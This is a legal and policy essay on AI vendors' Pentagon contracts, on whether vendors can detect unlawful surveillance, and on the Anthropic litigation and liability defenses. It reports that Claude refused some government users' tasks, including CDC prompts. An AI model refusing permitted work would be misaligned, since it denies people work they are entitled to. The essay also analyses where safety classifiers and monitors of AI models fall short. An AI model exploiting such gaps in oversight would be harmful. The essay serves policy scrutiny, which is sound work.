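Of the companies selling to the Pentagon, OpenAI has described the arrangement that would best let a vendor notice a breach. Its model runs in the cloud behind a safety stack that OpenAI operates, so the analyst's request would pass through the company's controls before he got an answer. Those controls include classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of prohibited use, and OpenAI can update them. It also says that its security-cleared engineers will help the government while cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

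A classifier could scan the analyst's request and any messages he attached, but these would not show that the deletion date had passed, because that information is in the command's records. An identically worded request would have been lawful before the deadline. Whether surveillance is lawful usually depends on facts outside the conversation, such as a court order, a supervisor's approval or the analyst's reason for asking.

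Some breaches leave traces in the text. For five episodes from the record, the table estimates whether a classifier would have raised an alarm if the agency had done the work with a language model.

| Past breach | What a classifier could have seen | What it would have needed to know | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | phone numbers compared with new call records | which numbers had the required approval | unlikely |
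| NSA upstream bundles | webmail pages with several people's messages | where the senders and recipients were | possible |
| FBI search for 19,000 campaign donors | a very long list of American names | whether any facts tied the donors to foreign intelligence | likely |
| FBI linguist's search for himself and relatives | a few names | that the names belonged to the user's family | possible |
| Homeland Security's phone-location purchases | location records and questions about them | that the agency had skipped a privacy assessment | very unlikely |

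The classifier works best when the request itself looks unusual, so it is least useful when an entire program is based on a mistaken reading of the rules and every request looks normal.

False alarms would be another problem. Suppose the command sends 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are unlawful. A classifier that caught 90 percent of the unlawful requests and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the lawful ones would raise 1,089 alarms a day, 999 of them false. OpenAI's reviewers would have to pick out the 90 correct alarms without the files that show each request's legal basis.

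Classifiers can enforce a ban on a recognizable activity more easily than a ban on illegality. OpenAI's March wording prohibits deliberate domestic surveillance, so the company could program its filter to block any request to profile a person in the United States. That filter might well catch the analyst's request about the sister, though not because of the missed deletion, and it would also block similar requests that were lawful. A vendor whose contract bans only unlawful uses would have little to program into a filter.

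Engineers working beside the analysts might notice things that software misses, such as an odd remark about where a dataset came from. But a clearance does not give someone access to every program, and during the warrantless wiretapping the White House kept the legal opinion even from the NSA's lawyers. An engineer who learned of a breach could report it to an inspector general, but could not describe it to managers who lacked the right clearance. The people at OpenAI with the authority to stop the work might therefore never hear the details.

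Anthropic could see much less. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security work. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores or the prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. These facts come from Anthropic's witnesses, who had a reason to stress how little control the company had, but the government did not dispute them.

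When OpenAI announced its deal, it complained that other labs relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work, which was true of Anthropic. Anthropic's policy banned mass surveillance of Americans outright, but Lin found that the ban was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation, though its prohibition is less clear than Anthropic's was.

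### When the vendor is further away

The military has often used Claude through other companies' software, such as Palantir's. An analyst using such software may never type a prompt. He may click a button marked "summarize", and the software writes the request and sends it to the model. Even if the model's developer had access to the prompts, it might see little of what the analyst wanted or why.

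Tillipman points out that when a model reaches the military through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern its use, with different rights and remedies. The developer might then have to ask the integrator to enforce a restriction against the integrator's own biggest customer.

Google's reported duty to change its filters at the government's request also weakens detection. Google would learn of each request, and a request to stop flagging searches about people in Ohio would suggest what searches the government planned to run. After the change, however, the filter would no longer flag those searches, and Google reportedly cannot veto the government's lawful decisions.

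The Pentagon has a serious argument for keeping vendors at a distance. A company that can monitor and block requests to prevent unlawful surveillance can use the same controls to interrupt a lawful military operation. In the risk memo that the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model because it had no evidence. The same worry would have a much firmer basis with OpenAI, which says it controls a live safety stack.

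### The other monitors

Inspectors general might find unlawful use that a vendor can't see. They have produced some of the most reliable evidence on surveillance, but their position has weakened. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, whose office would be the natural one to examine the combatant command. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The offices kept working, and the Justice Department's office published its review of FBI queries in October. Still, after so many dismissals, inspectors general have a reason to avoid confronting the White House.

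In January 2025 Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. The board's mandate covers only counterterrorism, so an inquiry into the businessman's purchases for a weapons program might fall outside it.

The FBI's internal audit office was short of staff and expected to lose more. It also checks only the FBI, so it would not review a combatant command's deletions. The command's own compliance staff and lawyers would be most likely to find any fault in them, just as NSA lawyers and analysts found several of the NSA's faults.

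None of these monitors works for the vendor. Inspectors general report to agency heads and Congress, and much of what they write about intelligence is classified. Even if the command's staff discovered the failed deletions, OpenAI might not hear about them unless someone in the government chose to tell the company. In past cases with a clear starting date, people inside the government typically took about three years to discover the problem.

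### Asking a question

Suppose an OpenAI reviewer notices that the sister's messages are six years old and wonders whether the command should still have them. The company's sensible first step would be to ask the command. The command's lawyers don't know about the fault either, so they would probably reply, in good faith, that the procedures allow the work.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a vendor takes a risk even by asking how its product is used. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software company that supports the Pentagon, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited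 the episode in his memo as one of the things that turned Anthropic from a difficult negotiating partner into a security threat.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that in a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its two prohibitions. Officers could reasonably object to phoning a company during a battle. That objection is weaker when the task is summarizing old emails, since a day's delay would rarely matter, but a contract that treats all of a vendor's questions as interference applies the same rule to both.

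### What the contract lets a vendor do

A vendor that still believes the use is unlawful can treat it as a breach of contract. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that OpenAI generally could not sue over the sister's Fourth Amendment rights, because they belong to her. But it could argue that the Pentagon had broken its promise to comply with the Fourth Amendment. Repeating the law in a contract therefore gives the vendor a claim it would not otherwise have.

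The value of that claim depends on how the Pentagon bought the system. Under ordinary procurement rules, the Contract Disputes Act requires a contractor to start with a written claim to the government's contracting officer. The contractor normally has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins months or years later, it usually gets money. This process suits payment disputes but does little for an AI company whose complaint is that an analyst read messages he should not have had, because the company has lost no money and the analyst has already read them.

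The government's powers are much stronger than the vendor's. It can order changes to the work, and it can end an ordinary contract for its convenience without alleging a breach. It is also the first to decide what the law allows. If a vendor stopped work over a disputed point of surveillance law, the government might accuse it of breaching the contract.

Vendors used to have a stronger position in commercial purchases. When an agency buys software as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point, and the agency has to negotiate for broader rights. The same can apply when an agency adds an AI feature to an existing software license. GSA's October clause has reduced this advantage for civilian agency purchases by overriding vendor policies that conflict with it.

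Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon appears to have used for most of these deals, fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties can adopt its procedures or write their own. A company with enough bargaining power could secure the right to suspend service while a court or a neutral expert considered a dispute. OpenAI negotiated in a few days and might have secured very little. It has published nothing about how its agreement resolves disputes.

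The main remaining recourse is to end the agreement. OpenAI says it could do so if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". But contracts often require the complaining party to give notice and allow time for a fix. If the Pentagon had 30 days to correct the problem, the command could repair its software and delete the sister's messages within ten days. OpenAI would then have no grounds for ending the agreement, although the summary might already be in an intelligence report. OpenAI would also have to prove the violation, and the evidence would be in classified records that the government controls.

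A large company would hesitate to end the agreement, because doing so would withdraw the model from everyone at the Pentagon, including people translating documents or planning supply convoys, over one command's mistake about deletions. It might also not be free to leave when it chose. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude on 27 February, he demanded that Anthropic help during a six-month transition and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't.

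### If the filter blocks a lawful request

A filter avoids most of these delays because it can stop a request before the model answers. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract also lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". If OpenAI's filter stopped the analyst from profiling the sister, and the Pentagon's lawyers were right that the request was lawful, the two terms would conflict.

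OpenAI would have a decent argument. The contract makes the grant "consistent with" well-established safety protocols, and OpenAI could describe its filters as part of them. It could also point to the March ban on domestic surveillance, or argue that a specific term on who runs the safety stack should prevail over a general grant, as courts often hold. The Pentagon could answer that a right to every lawful use means nothing if the vendor can block any use it likes, and that the grant is also subject to "operational requirements", which the Pentagon defines. Tillipman considers the question open because the terms that would settle it are unpublished. Those terms may be in the section on system oversight that the government redacted from OpenAI's February contract.

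Hegseth's January memo stated a preference for models without usage constraints, which strongly suggests how the Pentagon would want the conflict resolved. Yet the department accepted a deal that, according to OpenAI, gives the company more practical control than Anthropic ever had. Perhaps the Pentagon expects the filters to interfere rarely. It may also have kept a right to override them.

An appeals court has since made blocking riskier. In its September ruling on Anthropic's designation, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc. The majority counted this among the reasons the Pentagon could treat the company as a security risk. Some of the refusals may have been innocent. Lin describes an episode in 2025 in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and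 Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record shows that the agency was dissatisfied. If refusals of that kind can support an exclusion, a filter that blocked intelligence work during a war could support one more easily. OpenAI might therefore lose the Pentagon as a customer even if it won a dispute over its contract.

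### Can the government punish a vendor that refuses?

The government excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the exclusions in two courts. The cases have so far produced opposite results. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* cover their early stages.

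| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | designation under a 2010 defense law, Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| First ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no pause in the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on four of five claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
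| On free speech | the government punished Anthropic for its criticism | the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Further review | government appealed the March injunction; appeal on hold as of August | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear; undecided in late November |

Lin based her judgment first on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. She held that Amodei's public and private explanations of the two prohibitions were protected, even though they were part of a contract dispute, because they concerned the limits of government power over a new technology. As evidence of the government's motive, she cited Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's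 memo, in which he complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the criticism. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term was reason enough. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under similar restrictions for two years, had given it a Top Secret facility clearance and had recorded no supply-chain concern before March 2026. Michael wrote the risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that spring, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin took these events as evidence that officials did not believe the company would sabotage its software.

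She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation broke the 2010 law. Congress had aimed that law at an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because she thought Anthropic had offered too little support for it, and she ruled for the agencies that had taken no final action.

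The First Amendment part of the ruling protects a company that explains its objections, in public or to officials. The statutory part protects a company that simply refuses, because an open refusal is not covert sabotage. Lin's reasoning on motive depended heavily on the public quarrel, so a vendor that refused quietly could not assume it would win on free speech grounds. It would have to rely mostly on the wording of the procurement laws, which Congress can change.

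Neither Lin's March injunction nor her August judgment requires the government to buy Claude, and she noted that the Pentagon could remove it through ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic had itself offered several times to help the Pentagon switch. If a vendor blocked the analyst's request and the Pentagon responded by moving the work to a competitor, the vendor would probably have no case unless it could show that the real purpose was to punish its speech. At the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged, Lin asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin's order treats it as settled that this would be unconstitutional.

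The D.C. Circuit took a different view of nearly the same events. Its April order identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, and declined to intervene. At the May argument, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

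In September Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion upholding the designation. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The majority also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had openly scorned the designation in May, dissented.

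The majority's position is partly reasonable. The Pentagon can't fully inspect how a language model will behave, so it has to trust the company that trains it, and officials might sincerely trust a company less after a long dispute over how the military may use its product. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He had also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

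This argument's weakness is that it would apply to almost any AI company. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models, so the only remaining difference was how much officials trusted Anthropic. If that is enough to exclude a vendor, vendors must keep officials' goodwill to avoid exclusion, and they risk losing it whenever they question the legality of what officials do.

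On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic warned that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

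For now, the 2018-law designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, even though Anthropic won in California. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions in 2026 revenue. Few smaller AI companies could risk such a loss over the sister's messages.

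A vendor that discovered an unlawful surveillance program would also be less free to speak than Anthropic was. Amodei could publish his objections because they concerned contract terms and what AI makes possible. If a company learned that a command was using messages the command should have deleted, it would probably know this only from classified information, which its employees could go to prison for disclosing. It could complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not publicly.

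## Does the clause shield a vendor from lawsuits?

If the Ohio sister sued the company whose model had summarized her messages, the company would answer that it had agreed only to lawful uses. No court has ruled on that defense from an AI company. The closest precedent involves the phone companies that joined President Bush's warrantless wiretapping. They had a stronger defense because the government had told them in letters that the program was lawful.

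### The phone companies' letters

The U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed those letters, which the government had sent at regular intervals since soon after the September 2001 attacks, for an October 2007 report. Every letter stated that the president had authorized the activities, and all but one stated that the attorney general had found them lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, attributed that finding to the president's counsel. It presumably dates from March 2004, when the Justice Department refused to certify the program.

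At least one phone company, Qwest, wanted more than an assurance. According to the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive at the time, the NSA asked in 2001 for customers' phone records without a warrant or the FISA Court's approval. Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its proposal to the court, and the agency refused, according to a USA Today report quoted by EFF. CBS News reported that Nacchio's successor ended the talks in 2004.

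Nacchio later claimed that the refusal had cost Qwest hundreds of millions of dollars in government contracts. The claim is unproven, and he had a motive to make it. He was appealing an insider trading conviction and wanted to show that he had sincerely expected those contracts, according to the ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. He also dated the request to almost seven months before the attacks, so it may have concerned something other than Bush's program.

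AT&T (2006) would not tell Rhode Island's utility regulator whether it had helped the NSA, but it said that any cooperation with intelligence agencies was "strictly in accordance with law". A vendor with an "all lawful uses" clause could make a similar claim today.

By October 2007, customers had brought more than forty lawsuits against phone and internet companies, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. In the leading case, *Hepting v. AT&T Corp.* (2006), AT&T argued that a carrier is immune if officials assure it that the surveillance is lawful, even if they are wrong. Judge Vaughn Walker of the Northern District of California rejected the argument.

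AT&T relied mainly on two rulings from the 1970s about wiretaps under President Nixon. Courts had cleared a phone company of liability for installing a tap, both because the highest officials had assured it that the tap was legal and because it had played a "limited technical role", choosing no targets and overhearing no conversations. Walker saw a great difference between one wiretap and the alleged interception of nearly all AT&T customers' communications.

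He also thought Congress had since replaced any such immunity with a procedure. Under the wiretap law, customers can't sue a carrier that acts within a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or another authorized official. The certification must state that no warrant is required, that all statutory requirements have been met, and that the specified assistance is required. A carrier wouldn't need this certification if a general assurance also protected it from suit.

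AT&T's lawyer conceded at a hearing that the company could have refused to help. Judge Walker wrote that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal. He was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he took the customers' allegations as true and did not find AT&T liable. AT&T and the government appealed.

### How Congress ended the lawsuits

Congress acted before the appeals court had ruled on the assurances. Under Section 802 of FISA, which it added in 2008, a court must dismiss a suit against anyone accused of helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that one of five conditions applies. The judge can refuse only if substantial evidence does not support the certification. The conditions are that the company acted

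- under a FISA Court order,
- under a written certification or a national security letter,
- under a directive, such as those issued under Section 702,
- in a presidentially authorized counterterrorism program between September 2001 and January 2007, after receiving a written statement that the program was lawful,
- or not at all, because it gave no help.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that at least one condition covered each claim. The details remained classified, so the public never learned which companies had helped. Judge Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law and the dismissal of 33 suits in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

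The letters did not protect the companies from lawsuits until Congress retroactively made the letters a ground for dismissal.

The U.S. Senate committee supported immunity because it believed the companies had acted in good faith after the attacks, and it feared that companies facing huge claims would stop cooperating with lawful requests. But it noted that companies are uniquely placed to insist on proper legal papers before they help, and it did not want to remove their reason to insist. It called the immunity for Bush's program a "one-time response". Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the Judiciary Committee, objected that immunity would protect the administration from accountability, according to eWeek's *Senators Question Telco Domestic Spying Immunity*. The law did not, however, bar suits against the government.

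Section 802 is still in force, because the repeal of June 2026 covered only Title VII of FISA. An AI company could in principle benefit from it. But the condition that protected the phone companies ended in 2007, and a contract clause does not meet any of the others. The attorney general also decides whether to certify, so a vendor that had fallen out with the administration could not count on certification.

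### Yahoo and the protection of an order

Yahoo got the court review that Qwest had asked for. In 2007 the government served it with directives under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the surveillance violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. In 2008 the FISA Court ordered it to comply, and the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied while it appealed, and lost the appeal that August.

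Still, Yahoo was in a better legal position than AT&T. A judge had decided that the surveillance was lawful, and the statute barred suits over help given under a directive. Section 702 kept both protections, and a company can still challenge a directive before the FISA Court, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a company protected this way can't choose whether to help, because the court can hold it in contempt if it disobeys.

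An AI vendor selling analysis under contract gets no such order. A directive requires a company to help the government acquire communications. In the Ohio example, the command already has the sister's messages when the vendor starts work, under a contract the vendor was free to decline. Immunity for handing over messages therefore would not cover summarizing them, even if the agency collected them under Section 702.

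The same company could also receive a directive as an "electronic communication service provider." Foreigners abroad type private matters into chatbots, and the law's definition of that term has long included companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. In 2024, after FISA judges had ruled that one company fell outside the definition, Congress widened it to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants.

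Those words seem to fit an AI company that runs its own servers. If the Istanbul businessman used ChatGPT, a directive could require OpenAI to hand over his conversations, and OpenAI would be immune from lawsuits for complying. No public ruling has tested this reading, and after the repeal it matters only while existing authorizations last. A bill before Congress would restore Section 702 with a narrower definition.

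### What the vendor knew

Without an order, the vendor would have to argue that it did nothing wrong. FISA allows suits against people who use information from electronic surveillance when they know, or have reason to know, that the surveillance was unauthorized. The sister would have trouble suing under this provision because the NSA collected her messages lawfully, and the command broke the rules only by keeping them too long. A court might find that the statute does not cover that violation.

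The clause could help a vendor argue that it did not know the government was breaking the law. A contract limited to lawful uses is some evidence that the vendor expected the government to obey the law. That evidence would be weaker if its employees had seen signs of a violation.

The wiretap law also has a good-faith defense for a company that relied on a court order, a subpoena or a statutory authorization, but a contract does not qualify. The vendor could argue that it relied on Section 702 itself, through the agency's assurances, but the sister could reply that the vendor never saw the procedures that governed her messages.

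A vendor's monitoring could weaken both arguments. The phone company in the Nixon cases benefited from not hearing the calls. Anthropic was in a similar position because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff would make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that the company had reason to know. The controls that best help a vendor stop an unlawful search may therefore increase its liability if it misses one.

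Even a vendor that sees none of the messages might struggle to claim a limited technical role, because its language model reads them and selects what matters, whereas the phone company connected a wire. No court has decided whether a company "uses" intercepted messages when its model processes them, or whether the answer depends on whose servers the model runs on.

### The contractor defenses

Companies that work for the government have two further defenses, both named after Supreme Court cases. Under *Yearsley* (1940), a contractor is not liable for work the government ordered, if the government had valid authority to order it. The contractor in that case had built dikes that washed away part of a neighbor's land.

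Many lower courts treated this as a share of the government's immunity and called it "derivative sovereign immunity". The Supreme Court has since rejected that idea. In *Campbell-Ewald* (2016), the Navy had hired a marketing firm to send recruiting texts to people who had agreed to get them. A man who said he had never agreed sued the firm. The Court held that the firm did not share the government's immunity if it had broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions.

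In February 2026 the Court went further in a case about GEO Group, which ran an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees had sued over being required to clean common areas under threat of solitary confinement, and over a work program that paid $1 a day. As Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, the Court held that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense to liability but not immunity from suit, so a contractor that loses the argument before trial must normally go through the trial before it can appeal. The federal government sided with the detainees against its own contractor, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*.

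According to the Court's official summary of *Geo Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, the protection also "runs out" if the government's authorization was illegal or the contractor exceeded a legal one. An unlawful search nearly always involves one or the other, so the defense is weakest where an AI vendor would need it. The clause could even hurt the vendor, because if the Pentagon bought the model only for lawful purposes, the contract never authorized the unlawful search. The vendor's best reply is that only the analyst exceeded his authority, since the company delivered exactly the service the government ordered. No court has considered that reply for an AI system.

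The other defense comes from *Boyle* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch would not open under water. The decision protects a manufacturer from liability under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The defense overrides only state law, so it could defeat a claim for invasion of privacy under Ohio law but not a claim under FISA.

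In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six Supreme Court justices read *Boyle* narrowly. A Taliban operative working under the contractor Fluor had blown himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The Court let an injured soldier sue because the military had not ordered or authorized Fluor's alleged negligence. The majority also repeated that *Boyle* generally does not cover stock products, a category that could include an ordinary commercial AI model. The three dissenters thought the Constitution bars states from regulating security on a base in a war zone. A vendor supporting combat operations might still persuade a court with a version of that argument, but only where the military had made the decision at issue.

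Courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* covers services, as Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) explains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court has generally limited *Boyle* to military equipment. It is also unsettled whether a model running in the cloud counts as equipment.

The table applies the two defenses to three versions of an unlawful search.

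| What happened | *Yearsley* | *Boyle*, against a state-law claim |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asked for a summary of messages the command should have deleted | weak, because the command had no authority to use them | weak for a standard commercial model |
| The analyst asked who was helping the businessman, and the model searched for the sister unprompted | weak, because nobody ordered that search | weak, because the vendor chose how the model behaves |
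| The government had the vendor remove a filter that would have blocked the search | arguable for the removal, weak for the search itself | strongest, if the request was specific and the vendor warned of the danger |

In the third case, the government's written specification would protect the vendor. Google reportedly has to change its filters when the government asks, and it could keep a record of each request. OpenAI denies that it agreed to build models with "minimal refusal rates", but a signed term like that would also have supported a *Boyle* defense. The defense gives vendors a perverse incentive, since it works best for a company that lets the government dictate its safeguards.

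The remaining defense is qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. Unlike the other two defenses, it allows an immediate appeal if a court rejects it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether government contractors can claim it, and Walker denied it to AT&T.

### Why few cases would get that far

Secrecy probably protects an AI vendor better than any of these defenses. A plaintiff must show that the surveillance affected her personally, a requirement called standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and others who often spoke with likely targets abroad, because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The sister would face the same problem, because no one has to tell her that an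 analyst read her messages. Agron Hasbajrami learned that he had been surveilled only because the government prosecuted him.

Walker was more generous to AT&T's customers. He reasoned that if AT&T had intercepted nearly everyone's communications, each customer had suffered an injury and did not need to prove that the government had listened. People whose messages sit in a database could make a similar argument if a vendor's model had read the whole database. But AT&T's customers knew which company carried their calls, while the sister cannot know that her messages are in the database or whose model reads them.

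The government can also invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. It can do so even in a suit against only a company, as it did in *Hepting*. Walker let that case proceed because officials had already acknowledged part of the program. In 2022 the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that FISA does not displace the privilege.

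These obstacles combined in a suit that AT&T customers brought against the NSA in 2008. A judge dismissed it in 2010 for lack of standing, and an appeals court revived it the next year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. Lower courts later held that the evidence available to the customers did not show that the NSA had collected their messages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

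A vendor can't count on the state secrets privilege, because it belongs to the government, which may choose not to use it. The privilege can also hurt a company's defense. The U.S. Senate committee found that some phone companies could not get out of the lawsuits because secrecy prevented them from proving either that they had a valid certification or that they had never helped the government. Leaks can also give plaintiffs evidence that secrecy had kept from them. The "all lawful uses" clause isn't the source of this protection, since a vendor that had prohibited domestic surveillance outright would benefit from the same secrecy.

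### Exposure abroad and in public

American immunities apply only in American courts. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Belgium's privacy regulator found in 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, although the subpoenas were binding in the United States. The regulator closed the case two years later without a penalty, but by then SWIFT was moving its storage of European messages out of the United States.

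A company can also be fined for conduct that American law allows. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where surveillance law did not adequately protect it. The regulator did not need to show that an agency had misused anyone's data. A vendor's promise to permit only uses that are lawful in the United States would not be a defense against that kind of complaint.

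If one of the businessman's correspondents lived in Munich, she could complain to a German regulator, which would not have to follow *Boyle* or accept a certification from the attorney general. The hard part would be showing that European privacy law governs an American company's work on data the Pentagon already holds. No European court has decided whether it does. The risk is greatest for vendors with offices and many customers in Europe, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

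Legal protection does little for a vendor's reputation. In June 2013, leaked NSA slides listed Yahoo among the companies supplying data under Section 702. Yahoo had fought the government in court and was immune from lawsuits for obeying the order, but secrecy rules kept it from describing the fight. The government did not release most of the court papers until September 2014. The customers who boycotted OpenAI objected to surveillance that the law might allow, so a ruling that the company had broken no law would not have answered their objection.

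## What terms would protect a vendor better?

A vendor can ask for contract terms that don't depend on the word "lawful". The table lists six, each with a past breach where the term would have helped if a vendor's model had been doing the work.

| Term | Past breach where it would have helped | Main cost to the government | In a known agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic surveillance, with definitions | bulk analysis of Americans' phone records, 2006–2015 | loses some lawful intelligence work | partly: OpenAI's March wording, without definitions |
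| Notice of adverse findings | NSA alert list, which the public learned of four years after the court | more people read secret rulings | none known |
| Log of every search the model runs | FBI's unlogged filter | a sensitive log to guard | none known |
| Independent auditors with clearances | national security letter violations that FBI staff never reported | outsiders inside secret programs | none known |
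| Right to suspend one use | FBI's exigent letters | work stops during a dispute | none known |
| Exclusion of named agencies | all the NSA's failures | the agency needs another supplier | OpenAI reports one but has not published the wording |

Notice requirements, logs and audits leave every decision with the government and only make breaches easier to see, so the Pentagon has less reason to resist them than to resist bans, suspension rights or exclusions.

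### What "domestic surveillance" would have to mean

OpenAI's March wording bans intentional domestic surveillance but doesn't define it, so Carson's imaginary Pentagon lawyer could find ways around the ban. A contract could instead describe what the model may not produce. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in June, has definitions a vendor could borrow. One covers any dossier, watchlist, score, profile or similar record organized primarily around an identifiable person. Another defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer people's habits, movements, associations or routines.

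Under these definitions, profiles of the sixty Americans in the Istanbul intercepts would count, whatever the analyst called the task. A map of the businessman's contacts is a harder case, because a lawyer could argue that it is organized primarily around him, and he is a foreigner. Carson's single question about who in Tulsa went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York might also fall outside the definitions. A vendor could close both gaps by adding to them any list of Americans that the model selects by their traits or contacts.

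The ban should apply however the agency got the data. Otherwise, it won't cover purchased records. Incidental collection needs a more lenient rule because foreign targets write to Americans, and even Anthropic was reportedly willing to let Claude work on FISA material. The contract could let the model summarize the businessman's conversations with his sister but forbid it from building a record about her without a court order.

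"Intentionally" should also be removed, because similar wording in Section 702 did little to restrain the NSA's upstream collection. A better test is whether the government knew, or should have known, what the model would produce.

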